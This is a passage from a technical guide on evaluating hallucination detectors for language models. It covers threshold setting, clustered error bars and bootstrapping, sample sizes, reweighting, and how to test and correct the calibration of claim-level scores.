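For scores that aren't probabilities, the tester can try every threshold on the validation data and pick the one with the lowest average cost per claim, $\pi(1-r)C_M + (1-\pi)fC_F$. The base rate $\pi$ should be the one expected in use. Using the base rate from a balanced validation set would make misses look too common and push the threshold too low. When staff time is the limit, the threshold is the score that produces as many flags as people can check.

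The tester must fix the threshold before looking at the test labels. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) chooses each detector's threshold on a separate set of 100 samples and keeps it for all 800 test items. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of pneumonia in children's X-rays, choosing the threshold on the test labels inflated balanced accuracy by 0.083 compared with choosing it on the validation data. The study used the test labels this way only to measure the effect.

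A validation set doesn't help if it was also used to build the detector. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, rejected sounds that were too far from a reference set of correctly detected coughs. The reference set and the threshold both came from the validation recordings, so those recordings looked unusually close to the reference set. F1 was 82.0% on the validation set and 34.3% on the test set.

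A small validation set also makes the threshold imprecise. If a tester uses 50 independent sound claims to set a 10% false positive rate, only five of them lie above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 4% or 20%. A published "recall at a 10% false positive rate" usually comes from a threshold chosen on the test set itself. That is acceptable for comparing detectors, but a tester should also report the recall and false positive rate on the test set at the threshold chosen on the validation set.

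### Choices that change the score but not the detector

Suppose a detector raises 20, 2 and 1 flags in three responses, and 16, 1 and 0 of them are correct. Pooling the flags gives a precision of 17/23, or 74%. Averaging the three responses' precisions (80%, 50% and 0%) gives 43%. The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen flag is correct, while the average gives a short response as much weight as a long one. Precision is undefined for responses without flags, so anyone averaging by response needs a rule for them.

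If a claim's score is the maximum of its token scores, it tends to rise with the claim's length. If each token of a correct claim independently has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the maximum exceeds it for about 10% of 5-token claims and 33% of 20-token claims. Taking the mean avoids this, but a long claim with one wrong digit can still get a low score. The tester should choose the rule for combining token scores on validation data and set a separate threshold for each rule.

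The same choice arises when combining claim scores into one score for the whole response. Bouchard and colleagues compared the average claim score with the score of the most doubtful claim. The average had a correlation with the share of correct claims that was 0.10 to 0.17 higher, partly because that share is itself an average. The score of the most doubtful claim is a more natural choice for finding responses with at least one false claim.

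The results also depend on whether claims or sentences are scored. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best AUC was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences. The base rate of errors was also higher for sentences (54%) than for claims (28%), because a sentence counts as false if it contains even one false claim. Some of the difference may come from opinions, which were removed from the claims but not from the sentences.

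Removing text that can't be checked often raises precision. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, reports a precision of 55% for its own detector and 31% and 28% for two existing ones. It attributes the gap to suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which its detector filters out and the others flag. This filtering is an advantage if the chatbot's users would see those flags. But if the tester had removed such remarks before scoring, the existing detectors would probably have had much higher precision. The new detector also had lower recall, at 81% compared with at least 97% for the others, so part of the gap in precision may reflect a stricter threshold.

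### Error bars when claims share a response

Claims in one response tend to be right or wrong together, because they share a subject. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the labels that lies between responses. If each response has $m$ claims, the variance of an average is larger than for independent claims by a factor called the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

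$$1 + \rho(m-1)$$

With 1,000 claims from 50 responses, $m$ is 20. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 208 independent ones.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

For a measured base rate of 20%, the 95% margin is ±5.4 percentage points at a correlation of 0.2, compared with ±2.5 for independent claims. The 0.2 is an assumption that testers should replace with an estimate from their own labels. It is plausible, since the correlation is 0.22 in the earlier example with familiar and obscure subjects.

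For a share, such as recall, a tester can calculate the standard error directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

For recall, $n$ is the number of hallucinated claims, $s_i$ is 1 if the detector flagged claim $i$ and 0 if not, $\bar{s}$ is their average, and $c$ indexes the responses. For precision, the sum covers the flagged claims, and $s_i$ is 1 if the flag is correct. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the one calculated by treating questions as independent.

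AUC and average precision need resampling, also called bootstrapping:

1. Draw as many responses as the test has, at random and with replacement. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take all the claims from each drawn response, repeating them if the response appears more than once.
3. Compute every measurement on these claims, keeping the threshold fixed.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measurement is its 95% interval.

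*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on simulated antibody tests, with six measurements from each of 100 pigs. When 45% of the random variation was between pigs, intervals from resampling single measurements contained the true AUC only 74% to 82% of the time, instead of 95%. When 98% was between pigs, the figure fell to between 55% and 65%. Resampling whole pigs gave about 94% throughout. Also resampling the measurements within each chosen pig made the intervals wider than necessary, especially when measurements from the same pig were weakly correlated.

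These intervals reflect only the chance involved in which responses are in the test, and label errors add further uncertainty. Resampling also fails when the detector made no mistakes of a particular kind, because every resample then gives the same result. The detector that found all 20 hallucinated peer reviews would get an interval of 100% to 100%, but an exact calculation allows a true recall as low as 83%.

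### Comparing two detectors on the same claims

Two detectors usually find the same responses easy or hard, so their scores rise and fall together from one resample to the next. The tester should therefore compute the difference between them within each resample. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores this connection and can hide a real difference. If $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ are the two standard errors and $k$ is the correlation between the results, the standard error of the difference is

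$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2k\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Suppose two detectors score the same responses and get AUCs of 0.80 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.02, and the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.8. The difference of 0.03 then has a 95% margin of ±0.025, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the detectors had scored separate sets of responses, the margin would be ±0.055.

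The *pROC* software package offers a test of this kind, but it resamples single observations. A tester with several claims per response needs to resample responses instead. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* handles the same problem in eye scans by drawing 874 patients and including every image from each patient drawn.

Comparing many detectors makes chance findings likely. If ten detectors are no better than the baseline and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is 40%. Holm's procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies this procedure to every pair of models.

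### How many responses to label

To estimate a share $q$ to within a margin $d$, a tester needs $1.96^2\,q(1-q)/d^2$ independent claims, multiplied by the design effect. For a recall of about 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 323 hallucinated claims before multiplying by the design effect. The table uses 20 claims per response and a correlation of 0.2.

| Base rate | Hallucinated claims per response | Hallucinated claims needed | Responses needed | Total claims |
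|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 516 | 129 | 2,580 |
| 5% | 1 | 323 | 323 | 6,460 |

These are minimum figures, because hallucinations are unevenly spread across responses. If most of them are in a few responses, the design effect is larger than one calculated from the average of one or four per response.

Spreading labels over more responses makes estimates more precise. A set of 1,000 labels is equivalent to 208 independent claims if it covers all 20 claims in each of 50 responses, but to 556 if it covers five random claims in each of 200 responses. However, labellers then have more responses to read, and there are fewer pairs of claims from the same response to compare.

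Detecting a difference between two detectors can take more data. Miller calculates that a test at the 5% significance level needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, if the paired differences have a variance of 1/9. For accuracy at a threshold, the variance is about this large when exactly one of the two detectors is right on 11% of the claims. With a design effect of 4.8, the test would need about 4,650 claims, or 233 responses.

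AUC has no equally simple formula, so it is easier to run a pilot. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. If a pilot of 50 responses gives a standard error of 0.02 for the difference in AUC, detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 175 responses.

### Reweighting when high-scoring claims are oversampled

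When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so testers often choose more claims with high detector scores to label. The raw results are then biased for the full set, but testers can correct them by weighting each labelled claim by 1 divided by its probability of selection.

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 claims and flags 1,000. The tester labels 200 random flagged claims, giving each a weight of 5, and 200 random unflagged ones, giving each a weight of 45. Of these, 120 flagged and 10 unflagged claims are hallucinated.

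| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 130 / 400 = 33% | 1,050 / 10,000 = 10.5% |
| Recall | 120 / 130 = 92% | 600 / 1,050 = 57% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 270 = 30% | 400 / 8,950 = 4.5% |
| Precision | 120 / 200 = 60% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |

Precision stays the same because all the flagged claims have the same weight. For AUC, *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (2019) weights each pair by the product of its two claims' weights:

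$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i > \text{score}_j]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j}$$

Here $i$ runs over the hallucinated claims and $j$ over the sound ones.

The recall of 57% is very uncertain because the estimate of 450 missed hallucinations comes from only ten labelled claims. Even if the claims were independent, the 95% interval for recall would run from roughly 45% to 77%. Labelling more unflagged claims would narrow the interval, particularly claims just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common.

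*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) divides paragraphs that may be about wages into ten groups by score and samples 60 from each. In a simulation, this reduced the standard error from 0.034 to 0.014 for recall and from 0.045 to 0.036 for precision, compared with random sampling.

Weights work only if every claim had a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a tester can't use them to estimate recall from a sample of flagged claims alone. The tester should record the selection probabilities when drawing the sample, and keep each claim's original weight when resampling responses to compute the error bars.

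## Testing whether the scores are calibrated

The cost rule for setting a threshold works only if a score of 0.2 really means a 20% chance that the claim is false. A detector is calibrated if this holds for every score $s$ that it gives:

$$P(\text{claim is hallucinated} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

A good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration. If a detector gives every false claim a score of 0.9 and every true claim 0.6, its AUC is 1, but none of the claims at 0.6 is false. A reader who sees "60% likely to be false" next to a true claim is misled, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every claim in the test. A detector that gives every claim the base rate of false claims is calibrated but can't separate true claims from false ones.

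### The Brier score and the calibration error

For claims, the Brier score compares each score $s_i$ with its label $y_i$ (1 if hallucinated, 0 if sound):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

In the ten-claim example, the squared differences add up to 1.75, so the Brier score is 0.175 (lower is better). Claim 4, which is false but has a score of 0.20, contributes 0.64 of the 1.75. A detector that gave every claim the base rate of 0.3 would have a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so this detector's score is one sixth lower.

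The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. To measure calibration alone, testers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into bins by score and compare each bin's average score $\bar{s}_b$ with its share of hallucinated claims $\bar{y}_b$. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ claims,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

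With two bins split at 0.5, the seven claims in the lower bin have an average score of 0.229, and one of them (0.143) is false. The three claims in the upper bin have an average score of 0.733, and two of them (0.667) are false. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.086 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.08, but five bins of equal width give a different value.

| Scores | Claims | Average score | Share false | Gap |
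|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weighted average of these gaps, the ECE, is 0.13. It changes with the binning, even for the same detector and claims. Claims 4 and 8 score exactly 0.20 and 0.60, which are bin boundaries. The formula that Amit and colleagues use would put each in the lower bin, which would raise the ECE to 0.20. With one bin per claim, the ECE is 0.34.

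Wide bins hide errors because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. Narrow bins hold few claims, so chance produces gaps between the scores and the observed rates. If a perfectly calibrated detector spreads its scores evenly over ten bins, its expected calibration error (ECE) will be about 0.10 with 100 independent claims and 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.08 on 100 claims is therefore no evidence of poor calibration. Chance gaps are larger when the claims come from a few responses.

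### What to report instead of one number

A reliability curve groups claims into bins by score and plots the share of hallucinated claims in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated detector, the points lie close to the diagonal. The curve also shows which scores are poorly calibrated, which matters if decisions depend on one part of the range. Putting the same number of claims in each bin avoids points based on a single claim. Each point should show its number of claims and an interval computed by resampling whole responses.

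Another option is to smooth the curve instead of using bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does this for the confidence models state in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a strong Brier score but a smoothed calibration error of 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost flat, so its stated confidence had little relation to its accuracy.

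Along with the curve, the tester should report the Brier score, the Brier score of always predicting the base rate, and how the average score compares with the observed base rate. In the ten-claim example, the average score is 0.38 and the base rate is 0.30, so the scores are too high overall. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also lists the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the five-bin table, this error is 0.45 and comes from one claim.

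Anyone who reports an ECE should state the bins and compare the value with those a perfectly calibrated detector with the same scores would get by chance. The tester can estimate these by drawing random labels many times, using each claim's score as its probability of being false, and computing the ECE each time.

### Recalibrating the scores

A tester can often correct poor calibration by fitting a function that converts scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If $z$ is the detector's score on the log-odds scale, $z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the new score is

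$$s' = \sigma(az + b)$$

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, $T$, and sets $s' = \sigma(z/T)$. Liu and Wu (2024) point out in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* that for a yes-or-no label this is Platt scaling without the constant. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can correct scores that are too extreme but not scores that are all too high. It could never bring the scores of the true claims in the opening example below 0.5.

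Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability that the claim is false. It finds the non-decreasing step function that fits the labels with the smallest squared error. On the ten claims, it assigns claims 1 to 3 a score of 0, claims 4 to 7 a score of 0.25, claims 8 and 9 a score of 0.5, and claim 10 a score of 1. The Brier score falls from 0.175 to 0.125, and each group's score now equals its share of false claims, so the calibration error is zero.

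That perfect result is meaningless, because the function was fitted to the same ten labels. It rates claim 10 as certainly false on the evidence of one claim. Recalibration therefore needs labelled claims that are in neither the detector's training data nor the final test. Training claims are unsuitable because an overfitted probe scores them far more accurately than new claims. Liu and Wu split their calibration and test data by person. Isotonic regression needs more calibration data than Platt scaling because it can fit many steps, while Platt scaling fits only two numbers.

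AUC depends only on which claim in each pair scores higher. A strictly increasing function never changes that order, so Platt scaling with a positive $a$ and temperature scaling both leave AUC unchanged. A tester can therefore check the code by comparing AUC before and after scaling. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.765 for GPT-4o on TriviaQA before and after both kinds of scaling. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the reported AUC goes from 0.532 to 0.495 with Platt scaling and 0.505 with temperature scaling. A negative $a$ would have reversed the order and given 0.468, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different data.

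Isotonic regression can change AUC because it creates ties. Replacing each score with the share of correct units in its bin can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins. Amit and colleagues found that this method gave the lowest ECE on SALT but made the ranking worse. A tester can keep the original scores for ranking and use the recalibrated ones only as probabilities.

Recalibration makes scores match the labels, including their errors. At the error rates from the audit by Obeso and colleagues, a true claim would have a 16% chance of being labelled "hallucinated", and a false claim an 81% chance. If those rates applied to every claim, scores calibrated to such labels would always fall between 0.16 and 0.81, even for claims that are clearly true or clearly false. At least the final reliability curve should therefore use human labels.

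### Correcting for a different base rate

Testers often train detectors on balanced data, in which half the claims are false, and use them where errors are much rarer. The scores are then too high. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is false equal the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by how much more likely the score is for a false claim than for a true one. Only the base rate has to change. If it was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ in use, then

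$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector trained on balanced data gives a claim a score of 0.8, the score's odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The base-rate odds of a false claim were 1 in training and are 1/9 in a setting where 10% of claims are false. The corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31.

| Score on balanced data | Corrected score at a 10% base rate |
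|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |

To flag claims that are more likely false than true, a system therefore has to use a threshold of 0.9 on the original scores instead of 0.5. The correction doesn't affect AUC because it is strictly increasing.

The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated on the balanced data, and that true and false claims each get the same range of scores in use as in training. The second assumption often fails when the training errors are artificial. In the peer-review test by Lin and colleagues, the false positive rate was clearly higher on real reviews than on those with inserted errors, so the real, error-free reviews must have received higher scores. Adjusting for the base rate alone would have left the probabilities too high. With a few hundred labelled claims from the real setting, the tester can refit $b$,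 or both parameters of Platt scaling, instead of relying on the formula.

### What studies of claim-level scores found

Han and colleagues describe their probes as well calibrated for most models, but the curves they show measure how well the probes rank claims. They discard the claims with the lowest predicted probability of being true, plot the accuracy of the rest, and find that accuracy rises as they discard more. For Llama 3.2 3B, discarding the lowest-scored claims beat discarding claims at random only after more than 70% were gone. These curves are not evidence of calibration, because halving every score would leave them unchanged.

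Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration on long responses. Their claim scores rarely reached an ECE below 0.1, and three scores based on networks of claims and responses consistently had an ECE above 0.6. One of these, PageRank, also had the highest AUC of any method on Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography answers. The likely explanation is that PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole network, so each claim gets a small fraction, while about 70% of the claims were true. Someone who read those fractions as probabilities of being true would doubt nearly every claim. An ECE for raw scores like these mostly shows that they need recalibrating.

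Dixit and Pandey calibrate their verifier's score with a logistic regression fitted on 10,000 held-out examples. The regression uses the score and six other features, such as how many candidate answers agree. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, removing this step raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0125 to 0.031 and the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.161. Accuracy also fell, from 84.7% to 77.5%, so calibration alone doesn't explain the difference.

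A very low ECE can accompany a poor detector, as the results of Abbasli and colleagues for GPT-4o on TriviaQA show.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.090 | 0.163 | 0.765 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.232 | 0.216 | 0.765 |
| Claim-level score based on repeated answers | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |

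The claim-level score has by far the lowest ECE, but its Brier score is worse than the plain text probability's because it separates true claims from false ones less well. Platt scaling more than doubled the ECE. A fit on suitable data shouldn't do that, so the calibration questions may have differed from the test questions.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the ECE of the claim-level method rose to 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o states these misconceptions with confidence. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for TriviaQA, because the method relied on agreement between samples on TriviaQA and on the model's own verdict on TruthfulQA. Still, the difference is a good reason not to assume that a method calibrated on easy questions will also be calibrated on misleading ones.

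### Errors that cancel in the pooled curve

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.3 to 1,000 claims, half of them dates and half occupations.

| Type of claim | Claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Occupations | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The pooled curve is perfect at this point, but the score is wrong for every type of claim in the test, so the tester should draw separate curves by topic, claim type and position in the response.

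Liu and Wu measured this effect on biographies of 8,541 people written by two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They formed 77 overlapping groups from the people's attributes, such as sex, and measured error as the squared gap between score and outcome, averaged over bins. For Llama 2 and a score based on repeated biographies, Platt scaling reduced the pooled error to 0.00022 but left an error of 0.058 in the worst group. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group.

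They then added a term for each group to the logistic regression:

$$s' = \sigma\Big(a s + b + \sum_g c_g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{claim is in group } g]\Big)$$

This cut the error in the worst group to 0.006, a gap of about 8 points, and also slightly improved the pooled error. The worst of 77 groups will always look bad partly by chance, but both methods were tested on the same data, so chance can't explain most of the improvement. The fix works only for groups that the system can identify when it scores a claim.

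Calibration can depend as much on a unit's position in the answer as on its topic. On SALT's computed tasks, Amit and colleagues found that the ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy falls over the course of these answers, and the token probabilities evidently don't fall with it. A single calibration function fitted to all positions would then underestimate the reliability of early units and overestimate that of late ones. We don't know whether the effect is as large for factual claims.

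When answers are based on documents, calibration can also be checked separately by source quality. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote supporting passages to include plausible errors. Token uncertainty stayed low on questions that three models had mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with a misleading one. This problem would not show up in a calibration set with only accurate documents.

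Splitting the claims into more groups leaves fewer claims per point. With 50 independent claims and a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin is ±13 percentage points, so the tester should choose a few groups in advance and use wide bins.

### From claim probabilities to a whole response

A user may want to know the chance that a response contains no false claims. Multiplying the claims' probabilities of being true gives this chance only if the errors are independent once the scores are known.

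Take the earlier example in which 2% of claims are false in half of the responses and 40% in the other half. A detector that can't tell familiar subjects from obscure ones gives every claim a score of 0.21, and these scores are calibrated. For a response with ten claims, the product is 0.79¹⁰, or 9%. The true share of responses without an error is

$$0.5 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.60^{10} \approx 0.41$$

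The product is too low because errors cluster in responses about obscure subjects, leaving more of the other responses error-free. If the detector gave claims a score of 0.40 in responses about obscure subjects and 0.02 in the others, the product would be right for both kinds of response.

Claim probabilities alone don't settle the answer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the limits for $m$ claims with probabilities $p_i$ of being true, whatever the dependence between them:

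$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

For ten claims at 0.79, that allows anything from 0% to 79%.

Scores can also be well calibrated for whole responses but badly calibrated for individual claims. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to state a confidence for each step when only the final answer has a label. If a wrong ten-step answer has a confidence of 80% at every step, the product is 11%, which looks reasonable for a wrong answer even though the individual steps can still be overconfident. A reliability curve for whole responses therefore can't replace one for claims.

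The probability that a response contains no false claims is exactly the product of each claim's probability of being true given that all earlier claims are true. A hazard model estimates these conditional probabilities. A simpler approach is to fit a logistic regression that uses a response's number of claims, average score and highest score to predict whether it contains any false claims. The tester then checks the resulting probabilities with a reliability curve in which each response counts once.

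Users who need only the expected number of false claims can add up the calibrated scores, even when errors are dependent. Ten claims scored 0.21 each give a total of 2.1, which is the correct average over all responses, although responses average 0.2 false claims on familiar subjects and 4 on obscure ones.
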